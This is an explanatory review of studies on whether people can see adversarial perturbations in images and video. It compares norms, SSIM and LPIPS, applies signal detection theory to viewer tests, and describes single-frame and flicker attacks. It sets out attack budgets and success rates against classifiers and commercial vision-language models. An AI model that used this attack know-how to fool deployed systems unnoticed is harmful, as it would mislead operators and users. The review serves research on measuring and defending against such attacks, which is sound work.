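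In the panda picture, the median participant noticed a change to a central square of 101 × 101 pixels at a strength of 6, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. A p-norm implies the opposite, that changing more of a picture by the same amount makes the change easier to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

In the revised version, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), they put a number on the mismatch. For each measure and picture, they divided the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest. A perfect measure would give 1. These are the ranges over the three pictures, based on the median of the participants who noticed a change:

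| Measure | Largest distance ÷ smallest |
|---|---|
| 3-norm | 11 to 18 |
| L∞ | 14 |
| L2 | 90 to 143 |
| Network embedding (L2 distance) | 381 to 683 |
| 1 − SSIM | 11,786 to 56,933 |
| Earth mover's distance | 42,919 to 68,457 |

Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of colour values into the other's. The network embedding is the list of 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. The 3-norm also came closest to human judgement in the 2019 analysis, which compared how widely each measure varied across all the just-noticeable pictures. Its value still varied at least elevenfold across those pictures, so it is a poor fit.

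The network embedding probably failed because both attacks targeted Inception v3, so they were designed to change its internal responses while changing the picture as little as possible. On the macaw, the just-noticeable embedding distance was 13.6 for projected gradient descent and 1.8 for scattered red dots. This explanation does not apply fully to LPIPS, which also uses earlier layers and can be computed with a different network from the one under attack. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS.

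In their results, people noticed the fast gradient sign method's perturbation of the panda at 4, so the common L∞ budget of 8 allows visible changes. On the cat, people did not notice a change to an 8 × 12 rectangle until it reached 35, but Inception v3 labelled the cat a lynx from 20 onwards. A defender who prepares only for changes of up to 8 would miss that attack, which most people would not notice either. These thresholds support the view of Gilmer and colleagues that a different ε would not solve the problem.

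Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used p-norms. About half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

The experiment used only three pictures, and people who expect a change and can return to the original will probably notice it earlier than a guard watching a screen. These limits affect the exact thresholds more than the comparison between kinds of change, since the same people judged every kind.

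### Why another study favours SSIM

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, judged similarity scores much more favourably. They perturbed 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, producing 360 pictures. Under controlled laboratory lighting, 18 people saw each picture next to its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with 15 computed scores.

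Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) agreed best with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be perfect. It models contrast sensitivity and masking for faint distortions and uses a separate method for obvious ones. SSIM's correlation was 0.936. Fezza and colleagues reject the L0, L2 and L∞ norms as substitutes for human judgement.

The range of distortions partly explains why SSIM correlates so well with the ratings collected by Fezza and colleagues but does so badly in the experiment by Sen and colleagues. Fezza and colleagues deliberately included everything from invisible changes to badly damaged pictures, and a score can rank these roughly correctly without locating the point where people begin to notice a change. The typical error in predicting the ratings was 0.42 grades for SSIM and 0.28 for MAD, on a scale where "imperceptible" is only one grade above "perceptible,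 but not annoying".

The two studies also tested different kinds of change. Fezza and colleagues used only attacks that follow the classifier's gradients, which mostly produce noise-like patterns. Sen and colleagues included a change to the red value of one pixel, which affects at most 49 of the roughly 86,000 windows over which SSIM is averaged in a 299 × 299 picture. The average therefore stays almost exactly 1 even if someone spots the dot, which probably accounts for much of the very large ratio in their table. SSIM is a reasonable guide to which of two noisy pictures looks worse, but a poor basis for limiting all possible changes.

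### Scores at budgets of 8, 16 and 32

Recent papers often report SSIM and LPIPS alongside the norm. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a collection of perturbed pictures for testing programs that detect AI-generated images. They attacked 24,000 pictures at each of three L∞ budgets and give these averages and standard deviations:

| Budget (pixel scale) | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
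| 8 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 more than doubles the LPIPS distance. At a budget of 8, the standard deviation of LPIPS is nearly as large as the average, so the same budget affects some pictures far more than others.

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, even at a budget of 8. They write that a lower LPIPS distance supports a claim of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility". They say that budgets of 16 and 32 cause clearly measurable structural changes, although they use 16 themselves and many authors treat it as standard.

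Comparing an attack's similarity score with that of an everyday edit can make the score easier to interpret, but it can also make the attack sound harmless. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports that its attack at a budget of 8 is comparable on LPIPS to cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it, yet describes the perturbation as "small but not invisible". Despite the similar scores, the crop only moves the picture's existing content slightly, whereas the attack adds a new pattern.

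SSIM and LPIPS can also give conflicting results. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an SSIM of about 0.96 for two versions of an attack, well above the RAID average at a budget of 8. But the two versions had LPIPS distances of about 0.24 and 0.38, close to the RAID averages at 16 and 32. The paper also notes that JPEG compression had lower LPIPS distances despite introducing significant artefacts.

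*Anti-I2V* (2026) protects photographs from misuse by video generators by altering them in a colour space that separates lightness from colour. It had the worst SSIM of six methods (0.80) but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). The paper argues that its SSIM and PSNR scores are misleadingly low because people notice subtle colour changes less. This is plausible, since some colour channels contribute little to luminance. But an author with several scores to choose from can usually find one that makes the attack look good, so viewer ratings are needed to decide between them.

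### Budgets that follow the texture

One proposed replacement for a fixed cap allows larger changes where texture will hide them. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), which alters pictures so that a search system can find copies of them more easily, compares the two approaches on the same picture:

| Limit | L∞ | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L∞ cap | 4 | 36.4 dB | 0.91 |
| Limit based on just noticeable differences | 23 | 34.4 dB | 0.94 |

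The paper describes the fixed change of 4 as visible in flat areas such as sea and sky, and the other as much less perceptible, although its largest change is almost six times as big. SSIM ranks the two in the same order, while L∞ and PSNR rank them in the opposite order. The paper also reports that, for changes this small, LPIPS captured masking and the effect of background brightness less well than older hand-designed models. Its claims about visibility rest on the authors' inspection of printed examples, so they show what a texture-based limit can achieve on suitable pictures but not how often viewers would miss the change.

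Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, did test viewers. Their method calculates the entropy of the grey values around each pixel:

S = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of nearby pixels with a given grey value, and the sum runs over all the values present. Entropy is near zero for a plain wall and high for foliage. The attack changes only pixels where the entropy is above a chosen threshold, so it leaves plain areas alone but may need larger changes elsewhere.

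They attacked 80 photographs with the basic iterative method, once with the entropy mask and once without. Both attacks ran until Inception v3 assigned the wrong label 99% confidence. Each of 35 participants then saw 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and said whether the two were identical. A third of the pairs showed the original twice, a third showed it with the ordinary attacked version, and a third showed it with the masked one.

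Participants called the masked pictures identical to the originals much more often than they did the unmasked ones, and more than half the time overall. But they called identical pairs identical more often still, and the difference was statistically significant. Göpfert and colleagues write that people did not perceive the masked pictures as different from the originals, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Their comparison with 50% is also too generous. Participants almost always recognised identical pairs, so a truly imperceptible change would have been called identical nearly 100% of the time.

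The masked changes were therefore harder to see but not imperceptible. Göpfert and colleagues point out faint artefacts around strong edges, where entropy is high but an irregular pattern can still stand out. Their mask also depends on a single picture. In a video, textured areas move, and a mask that follows them from frame to frame could introduce flicker.

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, suggest that a picture may need several budgets, depending on the texture of each region. Three of the four had also worked on the 2019 rating study. Their attack hides a chosen object from models that describe pictures in words, and normally has no norm limit. They compared it with capped versions on the model BLIP2-T5:

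| L∞ limit (pixel scale) | Hidden object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| 51 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |

Removing the limit of 51 made the attack more effective and improved both similarity scores. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to texture, because a cap can force the attack to spread its changes into flat regions. In their example pictures, the perturbations are more visible there. But the attack stops once it has hidden the object, so the uncapped version may simply have needed fewer steps. The experiment supports the case against one large uniform cap, but it doesn't establish what the separate budgets should be or whether viewers would notice changes within them.

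### Similarity scores as budgets

Researchers have also replaced norms with similarity scores. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) designs an attack to keep SSIM high and then uses SSIM to judge the quality of the results. Its good SSIM results were to be expected, because the attack optimised SSIM. An independent check would need human viewers, or at least a different score.

Laidlaw and colleagues went further and built both an attack and a defence around LPIPS. They start from an ideal measure, d*, of how different two pictures look to people. A change is imperceptible if

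d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*

where ε* is the threshold of visibility. Nobody can compute d*, so they use LPIPS instead, and look for the most damaging picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. This allows changes that norms treat as large, such as slight warping or recolouring, if the network's responses stay similar.

Training on pictures perturbed within an LPIPS limit helped a classifier resist other kinds of attack. It classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five attacks in the test, which included warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG encoding, although it had not trained on any of them. The figure was 12.3% for a classifier trained on L2 perturbations and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ perturbations.

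Laidlaw and colleagues also asked online participants to judge seven kinds of perturbation at several strengths, and found that LPIPS correlated well with the judgements for all seven. This is better evidence than most papers offer for a norm, and it covers a wider variety of attacks than the ratings collected by Fezza and colleagues. But a good correlation does not give the value of the threshold ε*. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that it may differ from picture to picture, the same difficulty that Sen and colleagues found with a single norm budget.

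An LPIPS limit is also harder to enforce than an L∞ limit. Clipping each value projects a perturbation onto an L∞ budget, but the set of images within an LPIPS limit has an irregular shape, so Laidlaw and colleagues can only approximate the projection. Because LPIPS is computed with a neural network, an attacker who optimises against it may find visible changes that barely change the score. On video, LPIPS misses flicker, as SSIM does, if the attacker computes it separately for each frame.

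## How often people detect budgeted changes in still images

Norms and similarity scores only estimate what people see. A direct test shows people pictures altered within a known budget and counts how often they report the change. Published results conflict for an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Viewers identified over 80% of altered pictures in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), but 27% in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Much of this gap may come from differences in how readily viewers called any picture altered.

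### Detection rates and false alarms

In some studies, viewers see one picture at a time and judge whether it has been altered. In others, they see a pair and say which picture is the altered one, or whether the two differ. Pairs make the task easier because viewers can compare the altered picture with its original.

Viewers may also be told in advance that an image might have been changed, or not told. All the detection studies described below warned them, so the results show whether people can detect a change, not whether they would notice it in ordinary viewing.

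A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Someone who calls every picture altered has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The theory assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of having been altered. The strength of this impression follows one bell curve for unaltered pictures and another of the same width, further to the right, for altered pictures. The viewer says "altered" whenever the strength exceeds a personal cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, so z(0.5)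 = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84.

Take a viewer who detects 80% of altered pictures and gives false alarms on 20% of unaltered ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. If she becomes more cautious or more suspicious, her cut-off moves and both rates change, but d′ stays the same:

| Viewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 36% | 2% | 1.7 |
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
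| Suspicious | 95% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Says "altered" at random, 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A cautious viewer can see the changes as well as a suspicious one and still have a far lower detection rate. A viewer who answers at random can have the same detection rate as a neutral viewer without seeing any of the changes.

In the theory, d′ for single pictures also determines how often a viewer should pick the altered picture from a pair. The expected share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. For a d′ of 1.7, this is about 88%. A viewer with this d′ can therefore score 36%, 80%, 88% or 95%, depending on the task and the viewer's caution.

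### Birds, one picture at a time

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online to judge photographs of birds, each 224 × 224 pixels. The instructions showed an unaltered picture beside one altered with a budget of 8, then another pair with a budget of 1, to make clear that some changes are hard to see. Each participant judged 50 pictures: ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

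Participants detected most changes at a budget of 4 and over 80% at a budget of 8, but almost always missed the smallest changes. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that an attack with a budget of 8 may be too noticeable to truly succeed, and that small budgets pose the greater risk wherever a human operator could spot a problem. In their tests, a budget of 1 was enough for a standard set of attacks to cut the accuracy of two ordinary bird classifiers from over 73% to under 0.2%.

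Four out of five pictures in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment were altered, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. The paper plots the false alarm rate but doesn't state its value, so d′ can only be estimated. With a detection rate of 80%, d′ would be 2.1 if the false alarm rate was 10%, 1.7 if it was 20%, and 1.4 if it was 30%. The false alarm rate was probably fairly low, since participants missed nearly all the changes of 1, and they would have labelled more of those pictures "perturbed" if they had often given that answer for unaltered birds.

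### Photographs altered to mislead commercial models

Zhao and colleagues tested their own attack, M-Attack-V2, which alters a picture so that commercial AI models describe it as something else. The attack is developed on openly available models and transfers to the commercial ones. Viewers saw 50 photographs in random order, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The detection and false alarm rates below are averages over ten groups of viewers, and the other two columns are calculated from those rates using the formula for d′.

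| Budget | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Detection rate with a neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that people looking for changes missed 58% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16. That figure is correct, but their false alarm rate was only 2%, which means they said "perturbed" only when they were very sure. They were much more cautious than viewers with a neutral cut-off, who would miss altered pictures as often as they gave false alarms. The study's viewers had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.85, which is higher than that of a viewer with 80% detection and 20% false alarms.

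At a budget of 8, viewers were four times as likely to flag an altered picture as a clean one. The perturbation was therefore not strictly imperceptible, although viewers failed to flag most of the altered pictures. They also flagged clean pictures more often at 8 than at 16, probably because viewers who find few obvious changes start to suspect ordinary blemishes.

The larger budget does not always help the attacker much. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 doubled d′, but it raised M-Attack-V2's success rate against the commercial model Grok 4.7 only from 98% to 100%. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate rose from 69% to 94%, and an attacker might accept a more visible change for that gain.

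### Faces in pairs

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, perturb photographs of a person to make it harder for others to train an image generator to imitate that person. Someone who posts altered photographs of her face has a strong reason to want the perturbation to be faint, since her friends will see them too.

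Xu and colleagues showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of face photographs at each of three budgets, which gave 780 answers per budget. Each pair showed an original beside its perturbed version. Volunteers could answer that the first picture was perturbed, that the second was, or that both were the same. They were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

The paper treats the 35% as chance level because a random choice among three answers is right a third of the time. But "both the same" was never the right answer, and a volunteer who saw no difference would sensibly have chosen it. Volunteers who saw none of the changes would have scored close to 0% if they answered honestly and 50% if they always guessed a side. So 35% could mean that volunteers saw about a third of the changes, or that they saw none and often guessed. The paper doesn't report how often they chose each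 wrong answer, so readers can't tell which happened.

It does give z-scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 for the three budgets as complementary evidence. Applying the function z to the scores of 35%, 60.8% and 88.3% gives almost the same numbers, so the z-scores add little information.

It is still possible to put limits on d′. Suppose that everyone who answered "both the same" had been forced to pick a side, and that half of these picks were right. The share of correct answers would rise, by an amount that depends on how many people had chosen "both the same":

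| Budget | Reported share correct | Share correct if forced to pick a side | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 50% to 68% | 0 to 0.6 |
| 8 | 60.8% | 61% to 80% | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 16 | 88.3% | 88% to 94% | 1.7 to 2.2 |

The lower limit at a budget of 4 assumes that volunteers did no worse than guessing.

### How far the studies disagree

Converting detection rates to d′ removes most of the apparent conflict between the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. At a budget of 16, Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 42% for single photographs, and Xu and colleagues found 88% for pairs of faces. The corresponding d′ values are 1.85 for the photographs and between 1.7 and 2.2 for the faces. At a budget of 8, d′ is 0.88 for the photographs and between 0.4 and 1.2 for the faces. These comparisons are rough, because they use average rates and different pictures, and because people can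 compare two pictures side by side more closely than the theory assumes.

The birds remain an exception. Even with a false alarm rate of 30%, the viewers tested by Redgrave and Czajka had a d′ of about 1.4 at a budget of 8, higher than in either of the other studies. Several differences could explain this:

- Participants had seen what a budget of 8 looks like before they began, so they knew what kind of noise to look for.
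- Each photograph came in five versions. A participant who remembered a cleaner version of the same bird could use it as a reference, almost as in a test with pairs.
- Photographs of birds often have a plain sky or a blurred background, where noise stands out.
- The attacks had different targets. M-Attack-V2 changed colour values by an average of only 5.9 under its budget of 8. An attack that moves every value by the full 8 makes an average change more than a third larger.

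Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The size of the pictures on the screen may also matter, but none of the three studies reports the screen size or the viewing distance.

### Four attacks with the same budget

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks directly, all with a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half of the pictures were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. In fact all 40 were. The last two columns convert the sizes that the paper reports for each attack to the pixel scale:

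| Attack | Share picked as perturbed | Mean absolute change | Root mean square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 | 9.2 |

Everyone had to pick 20 pictures out of 40, so these four percentages average 50% however visible the perturbations are, and they are not detection rates. M-Attack-V2 scored 32% here but 42% when viewers could flag as many pictures as they liked, probably because participants who had to pick exactly 20 chose pictures with AnyAttack's obvious noise instead.

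All four attacks have the same L∞ budget, yet participants picked pictures from AnyAttack almost three times as often as those from M-Attack. Part of the difference comes from how much of the budget each attack uses, since the two attacks that participants picked least also make the smallest average changes. But average size does not fully explain the ranking, because SSA-CWA changes the pictures more than AnyAttack by both measures and participants picked it far less often. M-Attack-V2 also makes larger changes than M-Attack but looked about equally clean. The form of the pattern evidently matters as well as its size, so no single detection rate applies to all attacks with a budget of 16.

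### Earlier tests

Early viewer tests often had people recognize the content of an altered image, which is easier than detecting the alteration. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) asked people to identify handwritten digits after an attack had changed about 4% of each image on average. People could still read the digits, but this doesn't show that the changes were invisible.

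In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that locate a person's joints in a picture, then asked 36 people to grade how visible the changes were in 31 pairs of pictures. The original was always on the left and the altered version on the right. A grade of 1 meant the viewer saw no difference, 2 that the difference was visible but not annoying, and 3 that it was annoying.

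Shah and colleagues did not report how many answers were 2 or 3. They fitted a bell curve to the grades at each budget and used it to estimate the chance that a random viewer would see a difference in a random picture. Grades can only be 1, 2 or 3, so a bell curve fits them poorly. The share of answers that reported a visible change can be bounded from the mean grade alone. If the mean is 1.44, for example, the share is between 22% (if all of those answers were 3s) and 44% (if all were 2s).

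| Budget | Mean grade | Chance of a visible change, from the fitted curve | Share of answers above 1, from the mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1% | 7% to 14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1% | 8% to 15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17% | 22% to 44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48% | 48% to 96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 78% | 77% to 100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 98% | 93% to 100% |

At budgets of 1, 2 and 4, the fitted curve gives a lower figure than the grades allow. However, some of the reported differences were probably false alarms. Viewers knew which picture was altered, and the study describes no identical pairs to show how often people report a difference that isn't there. Reported differences rise too steeply from 1 to 8 for false alarms to explain, so people did see many of the changes at 8. Shah and colleagues conclude cautiously that changes that are not annoying can be enough to fool these programs.

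Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, compared four attacks that make a face recognition program fail to match two photographs of the same person. Online workers first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one. They then judged ten faces each and could answer "altered", "not altered" or that they could not tell. Eleven workers judged every picture, and the majority answer counted. These were the results when the attacks had a limit of 16:

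| Attack | Majority answer correct | Average L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 95% | 11.6 |
| NES | 64% | 5.4 |
| Bandits | 60% | 5.8 |
| SimBA | 55% | 4.4 |

The limit of 16 applies to the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, so it is not equivalent to an L∞ budget of 16. Square uses its full budget on every picture, while the other three attacks stop as soon as the program fails. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that attacks that always use the full budget are much more perceptible. A universal perturbation resembles Square because the attacker cannot stop early on easy pictures.

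The percentages mix altered and unaltered pictures, so they give neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate. The majority vote also overstates one person's accuracy. If eleven workers independently choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. An accuracy of 55% or 60% over 100 pictures is therefore close to guessing. The 95% accuracy for Square still shows that workers saw most of its changes, and accuracy was 99% at a limit of 18 and 97% at a limit of 20.

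People also seemed to notice the attack more often in pictures of brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin. Smooth skin has little texture, so this fits the idea that plain backgrounds made the altered birds easier to spot.

### What a sound viewer study requires

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) set out a full procedure for testing whether altered pictures look real. They designed it for attacks without a norm budget, such as recolouring a picture, which they say lack the "norm-based guarantees of imperceptibility" of ordinary attacks. The results at budgets of 8 and 16 suggest that ordinary attacks have no such guarantee either, so the procedure is just as useful for them.

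To take part, people must read five test plates for colour blindness and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The altered pictures come from a photo editor, not from an attack, so that nobody learns what a particular attack looks like. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, although they had reported normal colour vision, and 16 failed the picture test. Another 5 later failed the attention checks.

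In the main part, each participant rates 50 unaltered and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The program picks the pictures at random, so participants do not routinely see both versions of a photograph. Six attention checks are hidden among them: three badly corrupted pictures and three that contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues estimated from simulations based on their first three experiments that 50 valid participants are enough, and they put the cost of a study at about £215.

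The analysis differs most from common practice. Researchers often look for a statistically significant difference between altered and unaltered pictures and, if they find none, call the change imperceptible. But a small or careless study can easily miss a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues require the opposite: the data must show that the difference is small. If μ is the average rating, an attack passes only if

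−0.2 < μ(unaltered) − μ(altered) < 0.2

and separate statistical tests confirm both limits. The margin of 0.2 comes from how much the average rating of unaltered pictures varied in simulated groups of participants.

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants, three that recolour pictures and three that use image generators. All six failed. The most convincing attack, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, against 0.59 for the unaltered pictures in the same experiment, and this difference of 1.1 is more than five times the margin. Unaltered pictures scored between 0.9 and 1.0 in most of the other experiments, so better fakes seem to have made people doubt real photographs too. The same happened with M-Attack-V2, where false alarms were more common at the fainter budget. Researchers can measure this effect only if they also show participants unaltered pictures.

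They also tried GPT-4o, an AI model that accepts images, as a cheap substitute for human viewers. It gave unaltered pictures high ratings and detected most changes from four of the attacks, but identified only 29% of AdvPP's pictures as altered. People gave those pictures negative ratings on average, so a model's failure to detect a change doesn't prove that people will miss it.

None of the earlier detection studies meets all these requirements:

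| Study | Viewers | Unaltered pictures for comparison | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 | One in five | Only on a chart |
| Zhao and colleagues, single pictures | Ten groups | Half | 2% and 6.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 26 | One in each pair, no identical pairs | None |
| Shah and colleagues | 36 | One in each pair, no identical pairs | None |
| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | 110 per attack | Mixed with altered ones | Not separated |

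None of the five studies describes attention checks or a test for equivalence, though Göpfert and colleagues included pairs of identical images in their test of changes hidden in texture.

The missing attention checks weaken claims of invisibility more than claims of visibility. People who click at random flag altered and unaltered pictures equally often, which lowers d′ and makes an attack look harder to see. Careless participants are therefore unlikely to explain the high detection rate Redgrave and Czajka found at a budget of 8, but they could help explain the 35% Xu and colleagues found at 4. Describing that 35% as chance level also treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none, which Fazlija and colleagues warn against.

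Zhao and colleagues come closest to a sound design, with equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures and both the detection rate and the false alarm rate reported. A researcher could run an equivalence test on their data with a margin set in advance, such as a gap of at most five percentage points between the two rates. The gap was 20.5 points at a budget of 8 and 40 points at 16, so M-Attack-V2 would fail that test at both budgets.

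## What viewers notice in moving video

A viewer can study a still picture for seconds, but a frame of video lasts only about a thirtieth of a second. Motion may hide a change that is obvious in a frozen frame, and flicker may expose one that is too faint to see in any single frame. Detection rates for still images therefore don't carry over directly to video. Hwang and colleagues showed people the same altered frames both as stills and inside moving clips.

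### One altered frame

Their attack changes a single frame of a clip. They tested it on 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of 400 human actions, against three action classifiers. They ran the basic iterative method on the frame that affected each classifier most, with L∞ budgets from 2 to 16 on the pixel scale. The last column gives their results for the earlier attack by Wei and colleagues:

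| Classifier | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

Changing one frame is enough to fool the classifiers because they rely on some frames much more than others. I3D's first layer combines five neighbouring frames at a time, and the last of the five carries about 59% of the total weight. SlowFast runs two networks side by side, one on all 32 frames and the other on every fourth frame, and the attack works best on the frames that both networks process. ir-CSN relies on frames more evenly, but at a budget of 16, changing even its least sensitive frame fooled it 75.4% of the time.

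For the viewer test, Hwang and colleagues altered four videos to attack three classifiers at four budgets each, which gave 48 altered clips. The procedure came from BT.500-13, an International Telecommunication Union recommendation on judging television picture quality. Fifteen participants watched an original and its altered version in random order, for three seconds each, with a mid-grey image in between, then said whether they had noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the original twice, to measure false alarms. Participants also compared the altered frames with the originals as still pictures, for two seconds each.

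Participants detected the altered stills fairly easily at the larger budgets, and the detection rate rose with the budget. They hardly ever noticed the same frames inside moving clips. They reported a difference in the altered clips even less often than in pairs of identical clips, so there is no sign in their answers that anyone saw the change. Because they had just seen the original and were looking for differences, this is stronger evidence than a failure to notice in casual viewing.

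The test was small, however. With four source videos, there were at most four distinct pairs of identical clips. If each participant judged each pair once, the false alarm rate comes from 60 answers. A measured rate of 10% would then be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 20%, and the test could miss a modest ability to see the change. Under BT.500, 15 viewers are enough to rate picture quality, but proving that people cannot see something generally takes more viewers. Hwang and colleagues also don't report the screen size or viewing distance.

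The clips in the viewer test lasted three seconds and contained one altered frame, shown for 33 or 40 milliseconds. An attack on live video has to alter frames repeatedly. Hwang and colleagues designed one that applies a universal perturbation to four frames out of every 32. Each of the four falls at a different position in the classifier's four-frame cycle, so one is always at a sensitive position wherever the clip begins. The perturbation fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70% of the time when computed from 1,000 videos, but it needed budgets of 32 to 64. At 30 frames per second, viewers would be shown almost four altered frames every second, each changed by at least twice the largest amount in the viewer test. The finding that people miss a single altered frame at a budget of 16 therefore doesn't cover this attack.

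### A budget over time

Attacks that change only some of the frames are called sparse. They can be described as having a second budget, for time. If r₁, r₂, …, r_T are the perturbations of a clip's frames, a sparse attack with a fixed budget requires

number of frames with r_t ≠ 0 ≤ k, and ‖r_t‖∞ ≤ ε for every frame t

The one-frame attack has k = 1. Wei and colleagues chose the permitted frames beforehand but set no ε.

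The limit k can matter more to viewers than ε does. On a 32-frame clip with ε = 16, compare a perturbation that changes every colour value of one frame by 16 with one that does so in all the frames:

| Frames changed | L∞ | Mean absolute change | L2 compared with one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 32 | 16 | 16 | 5.7 times |

A paper that reports only an L∞ budget of 16 could be describing either perturbation. The test by Hwang and colleagues supports the claim that people miss the first kind but gives no evidence that they miss the second.

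Sparse attacks can fail against newer models that answer questions about a video, because these models usually read only a small sample of its frames. If a model reads eight frames chosen at random from a 300-frame video, it reads any particular frame only 2.7% of the time. *FeatureFool* gives this as its reason for perturbing every frame. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, also perturb every frame, with a budget of 16. Attackers of these models thus have good reason to perturb every frame, even though this gives up the short exposure that makes a single perturbed frame so hard to see.

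### Flicker across the whole picture

Hwang and colleagues also showed their participants an attack that changes every frame, and people detected it easily. The attack, from *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* by Pony, Naeh and Mannor, shifts the overall colour of each frame. It adds one number to all the frame's red values, another to the green and a third to the blue, so a 90-frame clip needs only 270 numbers. This adds no pattern to any single frame, and viewers may mistake the flicker for changing light or a quirk of the camera.

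Pony and colleagues measure the flicker in two ways. Thickness is the average size of the colour shift, and roughness is the average change in the shift from one frame to the next. If δ(t, c) is the shift of colour channel c in frame t, on the pixel scale, then

thickness = 100/255 × average of |δ(t, c)|

roughness = 100/255 × average of |δ(t + 1, c) − δ(t, c)|

Both are percentages of the full range from black to white. Roughness includes the jump from the last frame back to the first, as if the pattern repeated. Here are three patterns for a 16-frame clip, each with an L∞ norm of 10:

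| Shift applied to all three channels | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| +10 and −10 in alternate frames | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| +10 for eight frames, then −10 for eight | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| +10 throughout | 3.9% | 0% |

Roughness distinguishes a rapid flutter from a slow pulse, which the L∞ and L2 norms cannot do. Like the norms, it does not account for the frame rate.

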